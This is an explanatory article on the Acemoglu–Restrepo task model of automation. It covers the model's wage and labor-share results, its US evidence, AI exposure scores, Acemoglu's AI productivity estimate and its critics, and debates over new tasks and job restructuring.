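# The Acemoglu–Restrepo task framework in the economics of AI: influence and criticism

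## The task model and how it became the standard

The Acemoglu–Restrepo task framework is a family of economic models that treat production as a set of tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed it to study automation, the use of capital (machines, robots, software and now AI) for tasks that people used to do. A task is any unit of work that contributes to output, and a job usually contains several. The models link the division of tasks between people and machines to wages, output and the labor share (the part of national income that workers receive). Economists first tested them on industrial robots and office software and now apply them to AI.

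### The older model

Before the task model, labor economists mostly explained wage inequality as a race between technology and education. Their standard model has two kinds of workers, skilled and unskilled, which in practice means college and high school graduates. Technology multiplies what each kind produces in an hour. The gap between their wages then follows one equation:

change in ln(wH/wL) = −(1/σ) × change in ln(H/L) + ((σ − 1)/σ) × change in ln(AH/AL)

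Here wH/wL is the skilled wage relative to the unskilled wage, H/L is the number of skilled workers relative to unskilled workers, and AH and AL are the productivity multipliers for each group. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated it at about 1.4. With that value and steady growth in AH/AL, the equation tracks the American college premium fairly well.

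The model does much worse at explaining the level of pay. When skilled workers become more productive, unskilled labor becomes relatively scarce, so its wage also rises, though more slowly. In the model, only technological regress can make that wage fall. Yet the real wages of less educated Americans did fall, as Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) point out in *Unpacking Skill Bias*. They also note that, with AL constant, AH would have had to grow by 11.3% a year to reproduce the rise in the college premium between 1963 and 1987. That would have raised total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all inputs combined, by at least 1.9% a year, but TFP actually grew by 1.2%. In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, Acemoglu and Autor (2011) had already called the model "largely silent" on low-skill wage declines. The model also could not account for the disappearance of middle-skill production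 and clerical jobs.

The older model also cannot represent a machine that displaces a worker, such as a welding robot that takes over a welder's job. It can treat a robot only as an improvement in capital in general. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) note in *Tasks at work*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Labor Economics*, that such an improvement always raises the real wages of every group.

### From Zeira to Acemoglu and Restrepo

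Acemoglu and colleagues trace the task model to Joseph Zeira's 1998 growth model. In it, output comes from many product lines, each of which can use either labor or capital, and the economy grows when inventions shift lines from labor to capital. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied the idea to inequality in 2003. They separated routine work, which a programmer can write down as step-by-step instructions, from two kinds of nonroutine work, which were manual work and work that involves problem-solving and complex communication. They argued that computers replace people in routine work and complement those who solve problems. They also matched these categories to occupational data to test the theory.

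Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 model has workers of low, middle and high skill and a continuum of tasks. Its logic comes from trade theory: just as countries export what they are relatively good at making, workers do the tasks where they have a comparative advantage, even if someone else is better at everything. The model clearly separates technology that makes skilled workers more productive from technology that takes over tasks workers used to do.

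Acemoglu and Restrepo added new tasks to the model in 2018. If automation only removed work from people, the labor share would keep shrinking. They showed that an economy can grow with a stable labor share if it also creates new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they described the two opposing forces in terms that economists still use. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks, and the reinstatement effect is the rise when new tasks go to people. From industry data, they inferred that displacement had sped up over the previous three decades, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity growth had slowed.

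Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) extended the model to many groups of workers with any pattern of comparative advantage, and derived an equation that relates each group's wage to the tasks it has lost. In a 2021 draft of that paper, they attributed between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the relative wage declines of groups that specialized in routine tasks in fast-automating industries.

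### How the model works

Making a smartphone takes design, component manufacturing, assembly, inventory management, marketing and other tasks, and extra marketing cannot make up for missing batteries. The model represents this with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ (lambda), which in the Handbook chapter lies between zero and one. Tasks are then complements, so when one becomes cheaper, firms spend a smaller share of their costs on it.

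Within a single task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time. Each invoice costs $3, so software that handles one for $2 gets the task. If the clerk's wage dropped to $18, each invoice would cost $1.80 and the clerk would get the task back. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) defends this assumption for narrowly defined tasks, such as welding car parts, where a robot can replace a person. Programming and maintaining the robot count as separate tasks, which people may keep. The Handbook chapter also assumes that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can do.

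Adding up the tasks that fall to one group, each with a weight for the group's productivity in it, gives the group's task share. This is the weight in production of the tasks assigned to those workers, and capital has a task share of its own. Older models had such weights too, but as fixed numbers. Here they move whenever tasks change hands, and the wage moves with them:

w = (y/ℓ)^(1/λ) × A^(1 − 1/λ) × Γ^(1/λ)

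In this equation w is the group's wage, y is the economy's output, ℓ is the amount of labor the group supplies, A is its general productivity multiplier and Γ (gamma) is its task share. The simplest case is λ = 1, where the exponents disappear and A drops out:

w = (y/ℓ) × Γ

The wage equals output per worker times the task share. If all workers are treated as one group, output per worker of 100 and a task share of 60% give a wage of 60. If automation then cuts the share to 50% and raises output per worker by 5%, to 105, the wage falls by 12.5%, to 52.5. Output per worker would have to rise by 20%, to 120, to keep the wage at 60.

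The example shows how pay can fall while productivity rises, which the older model ruled out. But it may understate the rise in output. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that firms can buy as much capital as they like at a constant cost, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Under those assumptions, automation always raises the average wage in proportion to the gain in TFP. In the example, firms would keep investing until output per worker had risen by at least the 20% needed to keep average pay from falling. Average pay can therefore fall only if one of the assumptions fails, for instance because capital is scarce.

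Particular groups can lose even if all three hold. This happens when automation is concentrated in a group's tasks, the group has trouble competing for other work, and the cost savings are small. Small savings weaken the productivity effect, which is the rise in demand for labor in the remaining tasks as costs fall and output grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. It displaces as many workers as a far better technology would but raises productivity much less.

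Displaced workers also compete for the next-best tasks they can do, which pushes down wages in tasks that other groups had held. By the chapter's estimate, a group bears about 45% of a shock to its own demand, and the rest falls on other groups through competition for tasks. These ripple effects reduce the first group's losses but can lower the pay of people whose own tasks have not been automated.

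### Four kinds of technology

Much of the model's appeal is that it separates technologies that the older approach treated as the same. The table shows the results Acemoglu and colleagues derive assuming that tasks are complements and there are no ripple effects.

| Technology | Example | Effect on wages | Effect on the labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Robots take over welding | Average wage rises; displaced groups may lose | Falls |
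| New tasks | Programming becomes an occupation | Rise for the groups that get the tasks | Rises |
| Labor-augmenting | A lighter, sturdier hammer | Average wage rises; the groups that become more productive may lose | Unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting, in tasks that machines already do | Better inventory software replaces older software | Rise for every group | Rises slightly |

A carpenter with a better hammer frames more walls in a day, but builders need only so many walls, because walls are useful only with roofs, wiring and plumbing. The price of framing can then fall by more than the carpenter's output rises, and most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a technology that "augments" workers does not necessarily raise their pay. New tasks avoid this problem because they spread the same workers over a wider range of work instead of increasing output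 in the same few tasks.

When ripple effects are included, the results for the two augmenting technologies are less clear-cut and the labor share can move either way, but the effects still differ greatly in size. In the chapter's estimated model, automation that targets the tasks of high school dropouts and raises TFP by 1% lowers their wages by about 22% and raises those of college graduates by 8%. If the same TFP gain comes from making dropouts more productive at everything, both groups' wages rise by about 2%. If it comes from making dropouts more productive only in the tasks they already do, their wages fall by about 2%. A modest amount of automation can therefore increase inequality substantially without the burst of productivity growth that the older model needed.

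### The evidence from US wages

The fullest test of the model is in the same chapter. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad. They then asked whether the groups that lost the most tasks between 1980 and 2016 also fell behind in hourly pay.

No statistical office records lost tasks, so the authors inferred them from the decline in each industry's labor share. They kept only the part of the decline predicted by three signs of automation: robots, dedicated machinery and specialized software. They then divided each industry's loss among its workers according to who held the routine jobs there, counting as routine the third of occupations with the most routine content. A group that earned much of its pay from routine jobs in car factories would therefore show a large loss. They measured new tasks by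 new job titles. By these measures, automation took away 19% of the average worker's task share and new tasks added 22%. Workers without a college degree lost between 20% and 30% of their task share to automation, while graduates were mostly unaffected.

The fit with wages is close. Losing 10 percentage points more tasks to automation was associated with wages about 12% lower relative to other groups, and gaining 10 points more new tasks with wages 8.5% higher. The measures of automation and new tasks alone account for 67% of the differences in wage growth between groups. The paper gives a range of 67% to 84% for their contribution, but the upper figure is the share explained by a whole regression that also includes education, gender and industry trends. The task measures account for 78 to 80 points in the fullest versions. Education, which represents the skill-augmenting technology of the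 older model, adds only a few points even when combined with gender and the industry controls.

These are correlations, and they rest on the assumption that automation displaces only people in routine jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects when they ran the regressions separately for workers with and without a college degree. This makes it less likely that the measure simply reflects differences in education, which was a concern because displacement fell so heavily on people without degrees.

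Regressions of this kind measure only automation's effect on relative wages, because the constant absorbs any effect common to all workers. The full model also estimates changes in wage levels, using some numbers from other studies. The value of λ, 0.5, comes from Danish manufacturing. The cost saving of 30% comes from studies of industrial robots but is applied to automation in every industry. On these assumptions, automation explains 55% of the wage changes between groups and new tasks explain 9%. Automation lowered the real wages of high school graduates by 4.3% and of people who had not finished high school by 8.1%, and raised those of college graduates by 17.6%. It raised the average wage by only 4.4% over the whole period. With new tasks, industry productivity and markups included, the model overpredicts average wage growth, giving 23% against an actual figure of about 5%.

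Evidence from industries and firms supports the same conclusion. Across 44 US industries from 1987 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that 10% more displacement was associated with an 8% rise in demand for college graduates relative to high school graduates. Restrepo reports that firms that automate usually see their labor share fall, even though they often add staff faster than their competitors. He cautions that this hiring does not necessarily mean workers in general benefit, because a firm that automates can grow at the expense of firms that did not.

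### Two puzzles

Acemoglu and colleagues end with two results that their model cannot explain. The first, which they call the missing technology puzzle, concerns the pay of graduates. The United States had far more graduates in 2016 than in 1980, which should have lowered their relative pay, but it rose. Employers' demand must therefore have shifted enough to absorb the extra graduates and still raise their relative pay. Automation explains 14.5% of this shift, new tasks 2.1%, and industry productivity and markups another 1.5%, which leaves close to 82% unexplained.

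That number is compatible with the success of the wage regressions because the regressions cover only the wage changes people experienced, while the puzzle also includes the changes that rising education offset. There is therefore good evidence that automation drove most of the growth in wage inequality between groups, but very little that it drove most of the change in the underlying demand for skill.

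The incidence puzzle is that the estimated fall in employment is too large for a competitive labor market. When demand for a group's labor falls in such a market, some people respond to lower pay by working less, which limits how far pay drops. With λ at 0.5 and a labor supply elasticity of 0.5 (a 1% pay cut reduces hours by 0.5%), a 1% fall in demand can lower wages by at most 1% and employment by at most 0.5%. The regressions imply falls of about 1.25% in wages and 1.4% in employment. Lower elasticities would explain the wage figure, but employment cannot fall by more than 1% with any positive elasticities.

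The chapter conjectures that dropping the assumption of competitive labor markets would give "at least a partial solution" to both puzzles. Some workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, which gives employers an extra reason to automate their jobs. When that happens, these workers lose the premium along with the task. Those who would have stayed on at lower pay lose the chance, so employment falls further than a competitive model allows. The measured shift in demand may also be overstated if pay does not simply reflect supply and demand. This explanation is plausible, but the chapter does not estimate how much of either gap it would close.

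### Why economists adopted it

Even economists who want to change the model describe it as the standard one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call it the "workhorse framework in economics" for studying automation, but criticize it for ignoring the order in which people do tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of theory and evidence, says the model "now anchors analyses of AI's labour-market effects", but objects that the basic version compares the economy before and after a change and leaves out the months or years that displaced workers may spend unemployed. Others are extending the model to fill such gaps. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), for example, estimate a dynamic version in which AI can speed up, simplify or automate tasks while workers learn skills and change occupations. Citation counts are a rougher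 guide, but one online bibliography gives an undated count of 3,444 citations for Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 chapter.

The task model's fit with four decades of American wages probably did much to win economists over, since the older model could not account for falling pay among the less educated. The theory's convenience must also have helped. It reduces a complicated economy to a few task shares, and researchers can estimate its wage equation as a regression on public data. Data on work were already organized by task. O*NET, a US database, describes occupations by the tasks they involve, so a researcher can judge which tasks AI can do and add up the results for each occupation. Most exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, begin this way.

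## Tasks as a measure of AI exposure and growth

### How exposure scores work

Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock created the best-known exposure score for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They assessed whether an LLM could perform each of the 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities in O*NET, or help a person do it faster. GPT-4 rated all of them, and people rated the activities as a check. The narrowest version of the score counts only what LLMs could do at the time. A wider version adds what they could do with software built on top of them.

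Researchers score an occupation by combining the ratings of its tasks. Suppose a bookkeeper has four tasks, and AI could do all of the first, three-quarters of the second, half of the third and none of the fourth. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) converts ratings like these to numbers between 0 and 1 and averages them with equal weight, which would give the bookkeeper 0.56. Other researchers count a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, so two of the bookkeeper's four tasks, or 50%, would be exposed. Neither number includes a date or the cost of using AI, or distinguishes replacing the bookkeeper from helping.

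Language models rate exposure fairly consistently. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports that very different prompts produced highly correlated scores. The index is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as grasping objects, are often hard for machines. It correlates negatively with three indices from before LLMs, so the choice of theory matters more than the wording of the prompt. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings of exposure to older automation closely matched how routine each occupation was. This was an easier test because the automation had already happened.

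Newer measures are designed to reflect more closely what firms will do. *The atomic structure of work* uses Eloundou's ratings alongside an index by Gao and Huang, which combines AI's technical ability at an activity with the business risk of a mistake. If the risk is high enough, the activity counts as not automatable, however capable the AI is. Anthropic's Economic Index instead reports the tasks for which people already use its Claude models. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares these data with the older scores and finds that both put AI's reach at roughly 18% to 20% of total wages. The two sources differ much more on how much time AI saves.

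### Acemoglu's growth estimate

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, turned exposure scores into a growth forecast with one multiplication:

TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If a task accounts for 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. This calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which applies to small improvements in a competitive economy. Firms in such an economy already minimize costs, so reorganizing work after a small improvement adds almost nothing to the gain. For a given cost saving, the TFP gain is the same whether AI replaces workers or makes them faster.

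Acemoglu took the first input from Eloundou's ratings. He counted tasks in which AI could do more than half of the activities, weighted occupations by their total wages, and got 20%. A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues suggested that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. For the cost saving he averaged two experiments, one in which ChatGPT made people 40% faster at writing tasks and one in which an AI tool made customer service agents 14% faster. The average, 27%, applies only to labor costs. Multiplied by a labor share of 53.5%, it becomes an overall saving of 14.4%:

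0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

The published article gives the same estimate as the 2024 working paper, a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.064% a year. Acemoglu considers even this an upper bound, because the experiments covered tasks where success is easy to observe, which makes them easy for AI to learn. He assumes savings a quarter as large in harder tasks, such as diagnosing patients, which lowers the estimate to 0.53%. If firms also invest in proportion to the TFP gain, GDP rises by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade.

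The 23% figure is probably the weakest input. It comes from image recognition, and Acemoglu applies it to writing, programming and all other exposed work because he had no other estimate. He admits that this is "not an innocuous step". The saving on hard tasks is also a guess, as he acknowledges.

### What happens with larger inputs

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. When Acemoglu included an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56% faster with an AI assistant, the ten-year gain rose to 0.89%. Raising the profitable share to 30% instead, on the assumption that computing costs fall quickly, gave about 0.9%. The two changes together gave about 1.2%.

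Other economists chose much larger inputs than Acemoglu. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists his numbers alongside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and those from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute.

| Forecast | Exposed share | Share of that work AI takes on | Labor cost saving | Labor share | TFP gain |
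|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

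Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms. A value of 0.30 means that costs fall by about 26%, and 0.80 means about 55%.

Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's, although no single input is more than three times as large. Economists at the OECD estimated between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which falls between the two. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but adds a timetable for adoption, based on how quickly comparable technologies spread.

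Data on actual use also point to larger gains. According to Adhikari, they imply that AI makes people 9 to 12 times faster at the tasks they give it, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the experiments, and that it could add 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. Adhikari attributes the gap of about 16 times to the speed-ups, but in Acemoglu's formula speed alone cannot produce a gap that large. Someone who works ten times faster saves 90% of the labor cost, which is only 3.3 times the 27% he assumed. The gain comes near 1% a year only if one also assumes that AI does all the exposed work instead of 23% of it, which gives 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.535, or 9.6% over ten years. Data on use also probably exaggerate the average speed-up, since people tend to give AI the tasks where it helps most.

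By the same arithmetic, TFP would rise by at most 10.7%, even if every task in Acemoglu's 20% needed no labor at all. Forecasts of much faster growth must therefore assume that AI will affect far more work or bring gains that the formula leaves out. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4% to 5%, still far above what Acemoglu's inputs would allow.

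### What the estimate leaves out

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok objects that Acemoglu assumes exposure ratings and experimental results from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 will hold for ten years. He points out that few exposure estimates from 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing, which were rated among the most exposed a few years later. Later evidence has strengthened this objection. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that new models complete longer and longer software tasks and that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year.

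Tabarrok also objects that the estimate omits the channels that could matter most, including improvements to machines in tasks they already do. Acemoglu leaves these out because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over, and Eloundou's scores are indeed negatively related to exposure to robots. Tabarrok answers that the technology behind LLMs already helps to train robots, drive cars and detect card fraud. He seems to be right, and the omission could be large relative to Acemoglu's small total. If AI cut costs by 5% in machine-run tasks worth 10% of GDP, that alone would add 0.5%.

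Acemoglu also leaves out new tasks, although he agrees that they could raise productivity more than cost savings do. He finds them hard to quantify and warns that some, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, would do harm. In his rough calculation, based on what students would pay to get everyone off social media, harmful new tasks add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. Tabarrok replies that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect the harmful tasks to outweigh the good ones.

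Acemoglu also excludes faster science because large advances did not seem likely within ten years. That now looks too pessimistic. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research, citing protein science, AI research itself and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A proof does not raise GDP by itself, so the effect on productivity within the decade could still be small, but it is no longer safe to assume it is zero. Acemoglu's 0.66% is therefore an upper bound only for cost savings in existing tasks, and only if his inputs are right.

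### Productivity so far

Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that AI would add about 0.55% to TFP and 1% to 1.5% to GDP, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. In a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), he argued that useful applications can lag far behind a breakthrough. Speech recognition software was 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers gained little from it over the next two decades.

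The official statistics do not yet show a large effect. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. But this is extra spending, which is weak evidence of whether workers produce more. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agree that the effect looks small so far and note that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

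Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic reading, in which productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms are now benefiting from earlier investment. In this reading, firms have reached the upward part of a J-curve, where productivity first falls while firms learn to use a technology and later rises. Acemoglu uses the same curve to argue for caution, because one study of digital technologies estimated that the flat part lasts 20 years or more.

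Even a small effect may be enough to test Acemoglu's forecast. In July, Furman told Feng (*Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, 2026) that AI had perhaps added a total of 0.5 percentage points to labor productivity since 2019. Acemoglu's 1.16% rise in GDP is also a rise in output per worker, since his model holds the workforce fixed. If Furman's guess is correct, more than 40% of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years has already arrived. However, nobody can yet separate an effect of that size from the ordinary noise in the data. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov calculates that TFP fell in 2026.

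### From exposure to job loss

Exposure scores are harder to use for estimating AI's effects on jobs than its effects on growth. For his wage estimates, Acemoglu assumed that all exposure would take the form of automation. He found that AI would increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because exposed tasks are spread more evenly across groups of workers. He also found that it would widen the gap between capital income and labor income.

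Popular forecasts often go further and infer that if AI can do 40% of an occupation's tasks, employers will need about 40% fewer people. This assumes that tasks are separable, so automating one has no effect on the others and raters can score each alone. It also assumes that jobs stay fixed, so the scores can be added up, and that customers will not buy more when prices fall. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's site, explains that even fully automating a task can lead to more hiring if demand grows enough, and to layoffs if it does not.

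*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) challenges the assumption that tasks are separable. It builds on a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, output is the product of the tasks' qualities, so doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others.

Suppose a lawyer splits an eight-hour day evenly between reviewing documents and planning strategy. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities, the lawyer produces 4 × 4 = 16. If software then takes over document review at a slightly lower quality of 3, the lawyer can spend all eight hours on strategy, and output rises to 3 × 8 = 24. The job has an exposure score of 50%, but the lawyer now produces 50% more. Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise in such cases because the remaining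 task is worth more.

Automating one task also changes how good software must be to replace the lawyer at the other. Before either task is automated, strategy software of quality 2 would be enough to keep output at 16, because the lawyer could spend all day on documents. Once software reviews the documents, strategy software has to reach quality 8 to match a lawyer who works only on strategy. Scores that rate each task separately don't account for this change.

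Lawyers could still lose their jobs in this example. If each lawyer produces 24 units a day instead of 16, 67 lawyers can do the work of 100, so employment falls unless clients buy 50% more. The gain also depends on whether extra time improves the remaining work. If strategy gets no better after the fifth hour, output drops to 3 × 5 = 15, and the firm gains only if the lawyer can use the spare hours for other cases.

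### Chains of steps

Demirer and colleagues drop separability differently, by treating work as an ordered sequence of steps. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, with the person checking only the drafted report.

Suppose a person takes 20 minutes to fetch the data, while asking AI to do it and checking the result takes 25. On its own, the step should stay with the person. But suppose AI already does the analysis and the draft, the person needs 30 minutes to check each attempt, and nine attempts in ten succeed. The expected checking time is then about 33 minutes. If AI also fetches the data, and succeeds at that nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds 81% of the time and the expected checking time rises to about 37 minutes. Handing over the step therefore adds about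 four minutes of checking but saves the 20 minutes of fetching. AI can thus take over a step that a person does better, which contradicts the rule of comparative advantage at the center of the task model.

To test the idea, Demirer and colleagues combined Eloundou's human ratings with Anthropic's data on actual use and asked GPT to put each occupation's tasks in order. The steps that AI performs do tend to be adjacent. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI performs fewer of those steps where they are scattered. When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is also more likely to perform them where it performs the neighboring steps. These results are good evidence that the share of exposed tasks alone is a poor guide to AI use, though they rely on a language model's ordering of tasks and on data from one company's users.

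### Jobs that change shape

Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, imagines a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors, while a technician checks the quality of the hospital's software. If AI reads the scans, the hospital might give the radiologist the technician's work as well, which rewards people who can do many things, or keep two specialists, which rewards people who excel at one. A score for the old job's exposure to AI cannot be used to predict which the hospital will choose.

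The effects of automation also depend on whether it removes the more or less expert parts of a job, a distinction David Autor and Neil Thompson draw in work that Gans summarizes. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions and difficult clients. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most demanding part instead, more people qualify, and employment may rise while pay falls. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore have opposite changes in pay and employment.

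### How much of this counts against the task model

Defenders of the task model can reply that it never treated tasks as independent in the way exposure scores do. Earlier versions of the model treat tasks as complements across the economy, and so does Acemoglu. Gans and Goldfarb direct their conclusion at indices that combine task scores linearly. Acemoglu's growth formula is also linear, but for small changes it holds however tasks are linked, as long as the average saving is right. But experiments on single tasks may not measure that saving correctly, because they would miss both the lawyer's better strategy and the checks that a chain makes unnecessary.

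The reply works less well against Demirer and colleagues. The standard model takes the list of tasks as given and assigns each one without regard to neighboring tasks. In their model, firms combine smaller steps into tasks, so better AI can change what counts as a task. However, they show that an economy made up of many such firms can still have the kind of production function that the standard model uses. The problem is therefore most serious for predictions about particular occupations.

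Gans would also keep task analysis, which he calls "the right place to start". He would add records of how workers spend their time before and after a firm adopts AI, measures of the quality of the work left to them, and job advertisements that show new specialist roles.

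## Whether new tasks will keep people in work

Acemoglu left new tasks out of his growth estimate, but in the task model they explain why automation has not steadily reduced workers' share of income.

### What counts as a new task

In the Handbook chapter, Acemoglu and colleagues define a new task as one that did not previously exist in production and that firms, at current wages, prefer to give to people. To be worth adding, the task must also lower the firm's costs. In their equations, adding a task spreads production over a longer list of tasks, so costs fall only if the new task costs less than the existing ones do on average.

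Radiology illustrates the definition. X-ray machines created a new task, interpreting X-rays. Hiring a second radiologist because more patients arrive with broken bones expands an existing task, and renaming technicians "imaging specialists" doesn't create a new one. Better screens that let radiologists read images faster raise their productivity in an existing task, which in the model can lower their pay.

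The definition also assumes that people will do the new tasks. A footnote in the chapter acknowledges that some new tasks suit machines, such as cutting a newly designed part with a computer-controlled tool. Acemoglu and colleagues leave these out to save space and because they matter less for explaining past changes in wages. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of 1980 to 2016, but much less safe in a forecast about AI, where the main uncertainty is whether people or machines will do the new tasks.

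### How new tasks can balance automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model arranges tasks in a line from simple to complex, and people's advantage over machines grows with complexity. Automation advances from the simple end. New tasks appear at the complex end, and each one replaces the simplest existing task, so the line stays the same length. If automation and new tasks advance at the same speed, people keep doing the same fraction of tasks. The economy can then grow while labor's share of income stays stable, a pattern economists call balanced growth.

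Suppose production consists of 100 equally weighted tasks and people do 60 of them. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of income equals its share of tasks, so workers receive 60%. If machines take over ten of their tasks, labor's share falls to 50%. If ten new human tasks then replace ten that machines were doing, it returns to 60%. But if machines take four of the ten new tasks, labor's share reaches only 56%. At that rate, the economy would need about 17 new tasks for every ten that people lose to keep labor's share at 60%.

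Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) argue in *The race between machines and humans* that prices tend to bring automation and the creation of new tasks back into balance. Automation makes labor cheaper relative to capital, which makes it less profitable to invent labor-saving machines and more profitable to invent tasks that use labor. Inventors therefore turn toward new tasks, and demand for labor recovers.

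In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the labor share recovers after a burst of automation as long as the process of invention has not changed. If automation has become permanently easier to invent than new tasks, the labor share settles at a lower level. In 2016, they left open which case applied. They also found that markets can automate too much when some workers earn rents.

Even when the mechanism works, it works by making labor cheap, so workers are worse off until the new tasks arrive. More skilled workers usually benefit first because they have the greater advantage in complex tasks. Less skilled workers gain later, if the tasks become standardized enough for them to do.

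### New tasks in the past

In their 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured new tasks indirectly, from changes in each industry's labor share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain. They counted falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement, and concluded that reinstatement had weakened, which in their account helped to slow US employment growth. But if an industry automates some work and creates an equal amount of new work in the same years, the two cancel out in this measure. Anything else that moves the labor share, such as higher markups, can also look like a change in tasks.

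Job titles are a more direct measure, which Acemoglu and Restrepo had already used in 2016 with data from the economist Jeffrey Lin. Occupations with 10 percentage points more new titles at the start of a decade grew about 5% faster over the next ten years. This extra growth accounted for about half of the 17.5% rise in US employment between 1980 and 2007. But the Census Bureau adds a title to its index once enough people report it, so an occupation may have many new titles because it was already growing.

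The Handbook chapter's measure also uses Lin's data. It assumes that a new job title reflects a new task rather than a relabeled job, that every new title adds the same amount of new work, and that workers in an occupation share its new tasks evenly. On this measure, groups that gained 10 percentage points more new tasks than other groups worked about 26% more hours per person.

The chapter's totals are a 22% gain from new tasks and a 19% loss to automation. Taken literally, they mean that new tasks more than made up for the work people lost, yet the US labor share fell. One possible reason is that the chapter undercounts automation, since its three signs of automation explain only half of the differences between industries in how much the labor share changed. Another is that it overcounts new tasks.

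There is good evidence of overcounting. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the usual method assumes that 5% of its workers do new work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) instead matched the job descriptions that people wrote on census surveys to the Census Bureau's list of titles. They found that 18.3% of US workers in 2011–2023 had jobs whose titles had appeared since 1970, while the usual method gives about one in three. Their count is deliberately cautious, because they required a closer match for new titles than for old ones. But if the Handbook's 22% is too high by the same proportion, new tasks added only about 12%, which is less than automation took away. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different lists of titles and different years.

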